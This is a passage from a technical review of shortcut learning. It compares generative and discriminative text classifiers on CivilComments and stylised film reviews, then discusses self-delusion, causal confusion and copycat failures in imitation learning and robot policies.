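Correlation among causes might also explain some of the difference between the smoking game and Zhang and colleagues' results, because smoking, weight and exercise vary independently in the game. Researchers could test this by making the three causes increasingly correlated while breaking their links to the cues in a small, fixed share of training examples. If crowding-out is important in language models, accuracy on the shifted test should rise with the correlation.

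Model size explains less. The largest model did best in the smoking game, but larger models did no better with unfamiliar sentence patterns or misleading surnames. Prior knowledge could account for this difference. Pretraining data includes statements that smoking causes cancer, but it can't include the employers of invented people, and ordinary text wouldn't prepare a model for an arbitrary link between grammar and types of fact.

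## Does modelling the whole input protect a classifier from shortcuts?

A classifier that predicts a label from a text only has to learn what separates the labels, so it can learn little beyond a strong cue such as a surname. A model that also has to predict the text must learn more, because the cue reveals little about the remaining words. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, conclude that learning to predict the text protects classifiers from shortcuts. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found that it can make them more vulnerable. Both groups tested the idea on the same collection of online comments.

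### Three ways to classify a text

An autoregressive model can classify a film review by reading it once for each possible label. In training, every review follows a token for its label, and the model learns to predict each word from the label and the earlier words. To classify a new review, a program puts "positive" in front of it and adds up the log probabilities of all its tokens, then does the same with "negative". It chooses the label y with the higher score:

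score(y) = log p(y) + log p(x1 | y) + log p(x2 | y, x1) + ⋯ + log p(xT | y, x1, …, xT−1)

The first term, the prior, reflects how common the label is. By Bayes' rule, the label with the highest score is also the most probable one given the text. This is generative classification, and it is "label-first" because the label comes before the text.

A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x) directly. It takes the text as input and outputs a probability for each label, and its training loss measures only how well it predicts the label. Most discriminative text classifiers are encoders such as BERT, which are transformers without a causal mask.

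In the third option, an autoregressive model trains on each review followed by its label, with a loss that covers all the tokens. To classify a review, it processes the text once and predicts the label as the next token. Kasa and colleagues call this approach "pseudo-generative".

With a perfect model, all three methods would choose the same label, because the chain rule holds for any order. If writing style agrees with sentiment in 90 per cent of the training reviews, a perfect model of any kind uses style as 9-to-1 evidence for the matching sentiment. Any protection against shortcuts must therefore come from what imperfect models learn.

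One clear disadvantage of imperfect label-first models is that the label hardly affects their loss. Knowing the label can lower the total loss on a text by at most the label's uncertainty, which is 0.69 for two equally common labels. If a review has 30 tokens with an average loss of 3, that is less than 1 per cent of the total. A small network can lower its loss much more by learning spelling and grammar than by learning how positive reviews differ from negative ones.

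### Counting the same cue twice

A label-first model adds up evidence from every token, so it can misclassify an input by counting one cue several times. For example, a negative review might be written in slang, in a collection where slang is more common in positive reviews. The review contains "boring", which is nine times as likely in a negative review as in a positive one, and the slang words "lowkey" and "fr", which are each four times as likely in a positive review as in a negative one. The two labels are equally common, and the rest of the review is neutral.

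| Log-ratio in favour of "negative" | Each word counted separately | "fr" follows from "lowkey" |
|---|---|---|
| "boring" | +2.20 | +2.20 |
| "lowkey" | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| "fr" | −1.39 | 0 |
| Total | −0.58 | +0.81 |

If the model counts each word separately, the slang outweighs "boring" by 2.77 to 2.20, and the model wrongly predicts "positive". But people who write "lowkey" may be likely to write "fr" as well, whatever they think of the film. A model that has learned this assigns "fr" about the same probability under both labels when it comes after "lowkey". "Fr" then adds almost no evidence for "positive", and the model correctly predicts "negative".

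An autoregressive model can learn such dependencies, but small errors can add up over a long text and change the answer. Suppose the model has learned most of the dependence, so that each slang word after the first adds only 0.1 in favour of "positive". After nine more slang words, the style evidence reaches 2.29 and outweighs "boring" again. A discriminative classifier can also give slang too much weight, but its training directly penalises the wrong labels that result.

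### The case for generative classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that once a discriminative classifier can label most examples from a spurious cue, it may memorise the few exceptions instead of learning the core features, which determine the label. A generative classifier keeps learning about core features because it still has to predict them. Li and colleagues expect it to give more weight to whichever features agree with the label most consistently.

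They compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, training all classifiers from scratch. The shifted score is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds (photographs of birds), CelebA (photographs of faces) and CivilComments (online comments). The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people in the training data are men. Camelyon17 tests classifiers on tissue slides from a new hospital. FMoW tests them on later satellite images, and its shifted score is the accuracy in the region where they do worst.

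| Benchmark | Standard training, usual test | Standard training, shifted | Best discriminative method, shifted | Generative, usual test | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

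The generative classifier had the highest shifted score on all five datasets. Its lead was largest on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it scored only half a percentage point higher than a discriminative classifier trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people.

The four image classifiers were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, not autoregressive models. To classify a picture, they add noise to it, try to remove the noise under each label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million in the smallest discriminative network, but larger discriminative networks did not close the performance gap. The diffusion models also used a pretrained component to compress the pictures. With a simpler compression method, their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7 per cent, still almost twice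 that of the best discriminative method.

CivilComments is therefore the only one of the five that tests an autoregressive classifier. With the label placed before the text, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 61.4 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for standard training, but its accuracy on the usual test was almost 11 percentage points lower. Li and colleagues also trained the same network to predict only the label, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7 per cent, and to predict the text followed by the label, which gave 35.4 per cent. Learning to predict the text therefore improved robustness only when the label came first.

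To explain the difference, they measured the gradient, which determines how much each comment changes the network during training. In the discriminative classifier, the gradient from typical comments soon fell almost to zero. In the generative classifier, it stayed about the same for typical and atypical comments, and grew slightly. This confirms that the generative classifier kept learning from every comment, but not that it was learning what makes a comment toxic, because most of its loss comes from predicting words, and the network can always find some way to make a particular comment's words more probable.

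### Why generative classification sometimes wins

Li and colleagues also used simulated data to compare a simple generative method, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), with a discriminative one, logistic regression. LDA fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, while logistic regression adjusts its weights to predict the label. In the simulated data, the label is +1 or −1. A core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and a spurious feature agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time. About a thousand other features are pure noise.

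With σ at 0.15, the core feature is reliable, and LDA ignored the spurious feature almost completely after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But with σ at 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both on average and when the spurious feature was misleading.

The reversal occurs because LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance within a class. With σ at 0.15, the core feature contributes 89 to the score on average, while the spurious feature contributes 4.4. With σ at 0.6, the core feature's contribution drops to 5.6, while the spurious feature's stays at 4.4. A feature that is right nine times out of ten should contribute only 2.2, the logarithm of 9. LDA doubles this because it fits a bell curve to a feature that takes only two values. The table shows the resulting accuracy with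 unlimited training data.

| Rule, with σ = 0.6 | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the spurious feature misleads |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 96.2% | 63.1% |
| Best rule for the training distribution | 97.5% | 84.3% |
| Core feature alone | 95.2% | 95.2% |

With enough data, logistic regression reaches the second row, which still makes some use of the spurious feature.

The noise features matter when data are scarce. With 32 training examples and strong noise, LDA beat logistic regression both on average accuracy and on accuracy when the spurious feature misled, because logistic regression used the noise to fit the training examples. With weak noise, logistic regression did better on both measures. With intermediate noise, logistic regression had the higher average accuracy, but LDA did better when the spurious feature misled. Li and colleagues place CivilComments in this intermediate range, but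 they infer this from the classifiers' scores rather than from measurements of noise in the comments.

### Evidence against generative classifiers

Kasa and colleagues object that LDA had an unfair advantage because its weights come directly from a formula and its assumptions suit Gaussian data. They instead compared two neural networks on similar simulated data with two noise features. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters. The generative network, which predicted each feature from the label and the earlier features, had 18,440. They trained both networks by gradient descent with the same settings.

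The discriminative network had higher average and worst-group accuracy at every training set size. Adding noise features brought the generative network's accuracy close to chance but barely affected the discriminative network. Lack of capacity doesn't explain this, because with 64 noise features the generative network had more parameters than the discriminative one (42,372 against 25,346). Kasa and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two transformers. The generative one used a causal mask to predict the features, and the discriminative one read all the features at once to predict the label. The discriminative transformer again had higher worst-group accuracy.

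Even at equal size, these comparisons were not entirely fair, because both generative networks described each feature with a single bell curve. Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature's distribution has two peaks, a large one where the feature agrees with the label and a small one where it disagrees. The other features don't help to predict which peak applies, so neither network could represent both peaks, however long it trained. If the peaks are far apart, a single bell curve overstates the evidence from the spurious feature, as LDA did above. Some of the failure may therefore come from this restriction rather than from generative classification itself. A language model doesn't have this restriction, because it can give any probability to any token.

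The experiment with film reviews avoids this problem. Kasa and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In the most extreme training set, 90 per cent of reviews followed the same pattern, in which positive reviews used slang and negative ones used Shakespearean English. They compared a label-first GPT-2 with BERT on reviews in randomly assigned styles. GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was near zero, while BERT's was about 27 per cent. The gap widened steadily as the link between style and sentiment grew stronger.

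Both models relied heavily on style, since even BERT's worst-group accuracy was well below chance. Kasa and colleagues report that both were about 90 per cent accurate overall, but that figure can't come from a test with evenly mixed styles. If a model fails on one of four equal-sized groups, its overall accuracy is at most 75 per cent. The 90 per cent figure would make sense for a test that kept the training correlation, where a program that used only style would score 90 per cent.

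GPT-2's near-total failure is what one would expect if it counted the evidence from style repeatedly. Style affects almost every word of these reviews, while sentiment may depend on one or two. If a model recognised the style from the first few words and counted it only once, style would be evidence of at most 9 to 1, however long the review, and clear sentiment would often outweigh it.

Kasa and colleagues argue that if GPT-2 were just bad at reading Shakespearean English, it would do equally badly on positive and negative Shakespearean reviews. But a model that can't recognise sentiment in a style may predict whichever label usually accompanies that style, and so misclassify only the reviews with the other label. GPT-2 and BERT also differ in size, pretraining and attention, so this experiment doesn't show that generative classification alone caused the gap.

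### The same comments, opposite results

CivilComments allows a more direct comparison of the two studies. Each comment is labelled for toxicity and for any identity it mentions, such as "female" or "Muslim". Kasa and colleagues trained networks of three sizes from scratch and also fine-tuned pretrained ones. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Classifier | 3.3 million parameters | 30.3 million | 120.4 million | Pretrained |
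|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.6% / 38.1% | 91.7% / 43.3% | 91.9% / 42.2% | 93.0% / 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first | 88.6% / 0% | 89.7% / 27.1% | 90.0% / 36.7% | 88.3% / 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label last | 89.3% / 3.8% | 91.6% / 52.9% | 92.1% / 54.0% | 92.5% / 40.6% |

The two versions of GPT-2 provide the cleanest comparison because they use the same type of network but put the label in different places. Moving the label from first to last raised worst-group accuracy by 17 percentage points at 120.4 million parameters, but lowered it by 26 points in the study by Li and colleagues.

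The smallest label-first network scored almost exactly what a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.85 to 1, according to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), so such a program would be right about 89 per cent of the time and miss every toxic comment. The network's failure was therefore not due to a demographic shortcut. It had probably learned nothing useful about toxicity, which is understandable given how little the label affects its loss.

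Class imbalance affects the other scores too. In *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version of CivilComments, a pretrained discriminative model's worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0 to 69.2 per cent when it was trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Its average accuracy fell from 92.2 to 89.8 per cent. The worst-group gain was larger than the one Li and colleagues obtained by switching from standard training to a generative classifier, and it did not require modelling the text.

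Li and colleagues' label-first classifier may have benefited from a similar shift towards answering "toxic". Its average accuracy of 79.8 per cent is lower than a classifier would get by always answering "non-toxic". If it caught at least 61 per cent of toxic comments, it must have wrongly flagged about 18 to 23 per cent of the non-toxic ones. The standard classifier wrongly flagged at most about 11 per cent of them.

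Li and colleagues and Kasa and colleagues may have treated the prior differently, which could explain much of the gap between their label-first results. Li and colleagues include the prior in their general rule but leave it out when they describe the text classifier. Kasa and colleagues say their rule assumes equal priors, but their formula also adds the log probability of the label token. On this dataset, including the prior adds 2.06 to the score for "non-toxic", which could change the answer for many comments.

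It would not explain why their label-last results also differ (35.4 and 54.0 per cent), since both label-last models averaged about 92 per cent accuracy. The studies differed in several other ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive network | Llama-style, up to 42 million parameters | GPT-2, 3.3 to 137 million |
| Discriminative network | Encoder with 67 million parameters, and the same autoregressive network | BERT, 3.3 to 120 million |
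| Pretraining | None | None for three sizes, plus a pretrained version |
| Model selection | Accuracy with both classes weighted equally | F1 with classes weighted by frequency |
| Identity groups | Standard *WILDS* groups | "Jewish" replaces "other religions", and a narrower category replaces "LGBTQ" |

The effect of architecture may come from how well each network trained. Li and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings for their label-first model and compared them by how well the model predicted the text. Kasa and colleagues report a single learning rate for all their language models, which may have suited some better than others.

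Pretraining is not the main cause of the disagreement, because the label-first GPT-2 also did worse than BERT when both were trained from scratch. The pretrained GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than the largest one trained from scratch in both arrangements, but Kasa and colleagues used only one random seed. *WILDS* reports that scores on this benchmark varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points.

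Different model-selection metrics can favour quite different classifiers. Suppose one classifier correctly labels 97 per cent of non-toxic comments and 40 per cent of toxic ones, and another correctly labels 82 and 75 per cent. The first has the higher weighted F1 (0.90 against 0.84), so the method used by Kasa and colleagues would select it. The second has the higher class-balanced accuracy (78.5 against 68.5 per cent), so the method used by Li and colleagues would select that one, which is likely to have better worst-group accuracy.

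The minimum depends on which groups are chosen. In *WILDS*, the standard model did particularly badly on toxic comments that mention "other religions", classifying only 57.4 per cent correctly. Kasa and colleagues replaced that group with a narrower one, which could have raised or lowered their scores.

The amount of training data could also matter. In earlier experiments on nine text datasets, *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that label-first models generally did better than label-last ones when labelled examples were scarce, and worse when they were plentiful. CivilComments has about 269,000 training comments, so the higher average accuracy of the label-last models in both studies fits this pattern. But the nine-dataset experiments measured performance on ordinary test data, not reliance on shortcuts.

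### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Neither study establishes how much its classifiers relied on mentions of identity. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports group counts in which 31 per cent of training comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9 per cent of those that mention Christians. Identity therefore helps to predict toxicity. But most comments about every listed identity are non-toxic, so a classifier given only the identity would always answer "non-toxic". Its worst-group accuracy would be zero, as it would be if it ignored the identity too.

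Comparing a model's accuracy on comments that have the same label but mention different groups gives better evidence of a demographic shortcut. *WILDS* makes this comparison for a model trained to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments. The model correctly classified 93 per cent of non-toxic comments that mention Christians but only 72 per cent of those that mention Black people. Among toxic comments, it correctly classified 69 per cent of those that mention Christians and 80 per cent of those that mention Black people. A learned link between identity and toxicity can produce both differences, but a general tendency to answer "toxic" can't. Some groups may also be harder to classify.

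Li and colleagues offer one reply to the concern about class imbalance. Across many training runs, they found that label-first models had higher worst-group accuracy than discriminative models with the same average accuracy. However, making a discriminative classifier more likely to answer "toxic" can also raise its worst-group accuracy while lowering its average accuracy. Ruling out this explanation would require both kinds of classifier to flag the same share of harmless comments before their accuracy is compared across identities.

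Without that comparison, the two studies don't show whether putting the label first reduces reliance on identity, increases it, or mainly changes how often a classifier labels text "toxic". They also don't show what would happen with much larger language models. None of the text classifiers in either study had more than 137 million parameters, and a model that predicts text better should be less likely to count the same cue twice.

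## What happens when a model acts on its own predictions?

When a model drives a car, controls a robot or writes one side of a conversation, each of its outputs affects its later inputs, whereas a classifier that mislabels one comment doesn't change the next comment it reads. A correlation that was harmless in forecasting can mislead a model that acts, because the correlation held only while someone else chose the actions.

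Researchers have mostly studied this question in imitation learning, where a model learns a task from recordings of an expert. The model learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the model to predict the expert's next action and then has it carry out the actions it predicts.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that can occur when the expert knows something that the recordings leave out. Suppose a machine has two levers, and one of them is correct for the whole session, with left and right equally likely. The expert knows which one is correct and pulls it with probability 0.9 each time, but the recordings list only the pulls.

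A model that predicts the expert's pulls should treat earlier pulls as evidence of which lever is correct. A left pull is nine times as likely if the left lever is correct as if the right one is, so after three left pulls the odds are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, in favour of the left lever. The model predicts another left pull with probability 0.90, which is accurate.

Now suppose the model operates the machine itself, sampling each pull from its forecast. It has no information about which lever is correct, so its first pull is equally likely to be left or right. If it pulls left, it treats that pull as evidence for the left lever and pulls left again with probability 0.82. After three left pulls, it again calculates odds of 729 to 1, but its own pulls provide no evidence about which lever is correct, so the odds should still be 1 to 1. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

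The expert's knowledge of the task causes the expert's actions, which is why those actions are evidence about the task. The model chooses without that knowledge, so its own actions are interventions. With θ for the task, a for the action and o for the outcome, the two calculations are:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The second line leaves out P(a | θ), which supplied the factor of 9 for each pull. A model that uses the second line can still learn from the outcomes of its actions, but not from having chosen those actions.

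So far, the delusion does no harm on average, because a model with no information about the task can only guess. It becomes harmful when the model gets feedback. Suppose the correct lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the other lever 25 per cent. A failed left pull is then three times as likely if the right lever is correct, so three failed left pulls make the odds 27 to 1 in favour of the right lever. But a model that also counts its own three pulls as evidence multiplies the odds for the left lever by 729, which makes them 27 to 1 in favour of the left lever. It pulls left again with probability 0.87 instead of 0.13. Each further failed left pull triples the model's odds in favour of the left lever, when it should lower them.

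Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar game with five levers. The model settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs when it counted its own pulls as evidence. When it treated them as interventions instead, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

Self-delusion could also affect language models, because people who write text know things they leave out. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that wrongly says there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects the chatbot, but it soon repeats the mistake, because its own earlier sentence remains in its input and counts as evidence about the menu. The conversation is invented, so it doesn't show how often real chatbots do this.

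### Putting the model's own actions into its training

To prevent self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching", which trains the model on histories that contain its own actions. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action, then samples its own action and adds it to the history. The expert, who knows the task, reveals what they would have done, and the model's penalty is its log loss on that answer. The model learns to predict outcomes in the ordinary way.

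In the lever game without payouts, the model would pull left three times in a row equally often whichever lever was correct. The expert would answer "left" after half of these runs, so the model would learn to predict 0.5 instead of 0.90.

This method requires an expert who can answer questions during training. If the model chooses a different action from the one in a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because that recording may come from a different task. More recordings wouldn't solve this problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

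Self-delusion disappears when there is no hidden confounder. If the model can read a sign on the machine that shows which lever is correct, the pulls provide no further information about the task, so conditioning on an action and intervening on it lead to the same predictions. An imperfect clue also helps. If it makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of the right-hand lever, the model starts with three left pulls in fewer than 1 per cent of sessions.

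### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

A policy can also fail when its input contains everything the expert responded to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well, because braking usually lasts several moments. But on the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy may never start braking for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is hidden, the same network has to use the pedestrian to predict when the driver will brake.

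To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Policies that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies that couldn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better on new recordings but scored lower when it played.

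The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction loss than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99). But it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although collision counts varied widely.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) studies the most common form of this failure and calls it the copycat problem. Suppose a 100-step recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and driving off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the driver switches from braking to accelerating. But if that policy controls the car, the car will never move. The policy doesn't need the previous action as an input, because it can infer that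 action by comparing two camera frames.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks. They trained policies on pairs of frames, then tested how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the policy as for the expert. This is good evidence that the policies repeated actions, but a robot that gets stuck for a reason other than copying will also repeat itself.

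### Confounding or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures are not really about causation. De Haan and colleagues had described the previous state and action as a confounder, but in their experiments the policy could observe all the relevant variables. If a policy's input contains everything the expert responds to, P(action | input) equals P(action | do(input)). Behaviour cloning would then learn the right policy, given enough varied data and a flexible enough model. In the dashboard example, it would need enough recordings in which the pedestrian and the brake light suggest different actions.

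Spencer and colleagues instead attribute the failures to covariate shift, a change in which situations the policy encounters. Small mistakes lead to situations that the expert rarely or never encountered, where the policy makes more mistakes. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step of a 100-step drive. If it recovers immediately, it averages 0.1 mistakes per drive. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, it averages about 4.9, and doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number of mistakes.

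The best remedy depends on what the model can represent and which situations the expert has visited. If the model can represent the expert's policy, Spencer and colleagues recommend collecting more data. They found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on several common benchmarks, which they consider too easy to reveal the problem. If the model is too limited but the expert has visited every situation it gets into, developers can use a simulator to find which situations the model encounters often and give those more weight in training. If the model reaches situations the expert never visited, someone has to show it what to do there.

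Their objection is convincing for the dashboard example, but it doesn't apply to the lever game. In the recordings, the expert follows three left pulls with another left pull 90 per cent of the time. Giving this history more weight in training would not change that figure. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) argues more generally that remedies for covariate shift change where training measures the loss, but not the relation between the expert's actions and what the model observes. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that a truly hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data.

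### When removing history helps

Removing history from the model's input can help when the current observation already contains what the expert responded to, as in the dashboard example. It helps most when the expert rarely changes action, because the recordings then contain few examples where copying the previous action is wrong.

In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale used a milder version of this remedy for a self-driving car. They trained a network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of driving. They warned that such a network might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. To discourage this, they removed the car's past positions from half of the training examples. They also added artificial driving errors and penalties for collisions, so the final model's success doesn't show how much removing the positions helped.

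This remedy did poorly in experiments by Wen and colleagues, who hid the robots' speeds, which a policy could then estimate only by comparing frames. The table shows each method's average reward (higher is better).

| Simulated robot | Current frame only | Two frames | Two frames, earlier one randomly dropped out | Copying suppressed | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
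| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Two frames were better than one in five of the six tasks, even though the policies tended to copy. Randomly dropping out the earlier frame made performance worse in those five tasks and hardly changed it in the sixth.

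The method in the fifth column suppresses copying more selectively. A second network predicts the previous action from the policy's internal summary of the two frames and the correct next action. Training adjusts the summary to make this prediction harder. The policy therefore loses only the information about the previous action that doesn't also describe the next one. Removing all information about the previous action reduced the reward on Hopper from 1,086 to 322.

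Prediction error can be a misleading guide to reward. On Hopper, a simpler version of the selective method had about ten times the error of the ordinary two-frame policy in predicting the expert's next action, but it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

Removing history has a drawback in the lever game too. If the model's input leaves out its own past pulls, it can't wrongly treat them as evidence, but it also can't link each failure to a lever. After three failed left pulls, its odds stay at 1 to 1, when they should be 27 to 1 in favour of the right-hand lever.

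History can also help to correct for hidden causes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden variables that the expert can see from those that nobody can see at the time. For example, when choosing a profit margin, an airline's pricing expert knows about seasonal demand, which the data omit, but doesn't yet know the fluctuating costs that also affect the final prices.

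Past prices can help a model infer the season, but recent prices also reflect the cost fluctuations, which the model should not imitate. Shao and colleagues assume that these fluctuations add to the price and become unrelated to one another after a known number of steps. They use the older part of the history to predict the current situation, then fit the policy to those predictions, which are free of the current fluctuation. This removes the effect of the fluctuations. However, the learned policy still treats past actions as evidence about what the expert knew, so it would still be prone to self-delusion in the lever game.

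### Policies that use the past too little

More recent work complicates the idea that imitators rely too much on their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) compares two types of robot policy. Regression policies output a single best guess at the expert's action. Diffusion policies, now common in robotics, start with random noise and gradually turn it into a sequence of actions.

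The regression policies' actions were easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's were, as the copycat account suggests. In the diffusion policies, the link between successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the expert's demonstrations, even though these policies had access to a long history. Part of this gap could come from erratic movements after a failure, so it doesn't prove that the policies ignored their past actions. But suppressing information about past actions is unlikely to help a policy whose actions are already too loosely connected.

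Torne and colleagues instead trained the policies to predict their past actions as well as their future ones. This method, called past-token prediction, encourages the network to retain information about its past actions. Successive actions became about as strongly linked as in the demonstrations, and performance improved. On the harder simulated tasks, it kept improving as the researchers extended the history from 2 to 16 steps.

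Past-token prediction also improved results on real robots, in four tasks that require memory. In one, the robot had to transfer exactly two scoops, so it had to remember how many it had already moved. The average success rate was 70 per cent with past-token prediction and 15 per cent for policies without history. Policies that received history but did not learn to predict past actions almost always failed on three of the four tasks. They often failed to grasp or place objects properly, while policies without history tended to make the wrong decision, such as miscounting scoops.

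The network can also use its predictions of past actions to check its plans. It generates several candidate sequences and chooses the one whose past actions best match what the robot did. Generating five candidates instead of one raised the success rate by about 5 per cent on three difficult tasks.

### Selecting key frames

Past-token prediction is less useful when the same movement can have different results. A robot searching for a key may pull back from a drawer because it found the drawer empty or because it failed to grasp the key. Remembering the movement isn't enough to determine whether the robot should try that drawer again.

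*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the underlying problem is coverage, because there are far more possible histories than any set of demonstrations can include. For example, a robot that has to put two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl may miss any number of times, but it only needs to know how many handfuls are already in the bowl.

The method gives the policy the current images and a few past key frames. Once a second, a separate vision-language model answers a simple question about the camera images, such as whether a drawer is open. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system saves that frame as a key frame. The table shows success rates on four real-robot tasks.

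| Task | Current images only | Ordinary history | Past-token prediction | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Adding two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Replacing a mug | 0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Rebuilding a stack of pieces | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Mean of the four tasks | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

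With ordinary history, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into the bowl with an empty gripper. This suggests it was replaying a familiar sequence instead of responding to what it saw. Key frames helped most where past movements were ambiguous, but they were only slightly better than past-token prediction on the stacking task. People choose the questions for each task, so the method relies on their knowledge of which events matter.

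Another experiment shows that a network trained to track the right variable can still fail when it acts on its own predictions. In a simulated task, a robot had to enter a password by pressing buttons in order. Sobol Mark and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded the network for tracking how many buttons the robot had pressed. The network counted more accurately on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the robot's success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. The network had apparently learned to count using cues that were reliable only when the expert was in control.

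More data can sometimes solve the problem. On the mug task, policies with ordinary history eventually matched those with key frames, although performance first got worse as the researchers added demonstrations. This supports Spencer and colleagues' view that some apparently causal failures come from limited data.

### When copying is the exact solution

Copying the previous action usually solves the imitation task only approximately, because it fails whenever the expert changes action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where copying is part of the exact solution. The method adds a small correction network to a large robot model, which stays unchanged. When the robot makes a mistake, a human operator takes over, and the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the large model's.

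Suppose the large model would move the gripper 5 centimetres, but the operator moves it 3. The target correction is 3 − 5 = −2. If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can copy the 5 with its sign reversed, but it has to work out the 3 from the camera images. When the system adds the correction to the large model's action, the two 5s cancel. The small network therefore has to learn the operator's entire action, without benefiting from the large model's ability.

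Guo and colleagues prove that when a correction network receives the large model's action as input, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator's behaviour from scratch, for any amount of data. In a simulated task where the robot had to place a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a correction network with this input lowered the success rate to 40 per cent, while adding one without it raised the rate to 95 per cent.

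Cloning the operator would work well with enough corrections and a large enough network, even though the large model's action would still cancel out. The practical problem is that a small network has to learn a difficult task from a few examples. The proof applies only to learning corrections, because there the target itself contains the large model's action. In the traffic-light example, the expert's next action does not contain the previous one, so copying the previous action remains an imperfect shortcut.

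### Training on the results of the model's own actions

A model that trains on its own attempts can learn what happens in the situations it creates. One method, DAgger, lets the model act and then asks an expert what they would have done in the situations it reached. In Wen and colleagues' Walker2D task, ordinary imitation with two frames earned a reward of 592. DAgger earned 701 with 100 questions to the expert and 2,170 with 1,000, while the expert earned 2,428.

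DAgger was designed for covariate shift, which it can address by adding examples of unfamiliar situations. Like counterfactual teaching, it can also address hidden confounding, because an expert who knows the hidden task won't treat the model's actions as evidence about that task.

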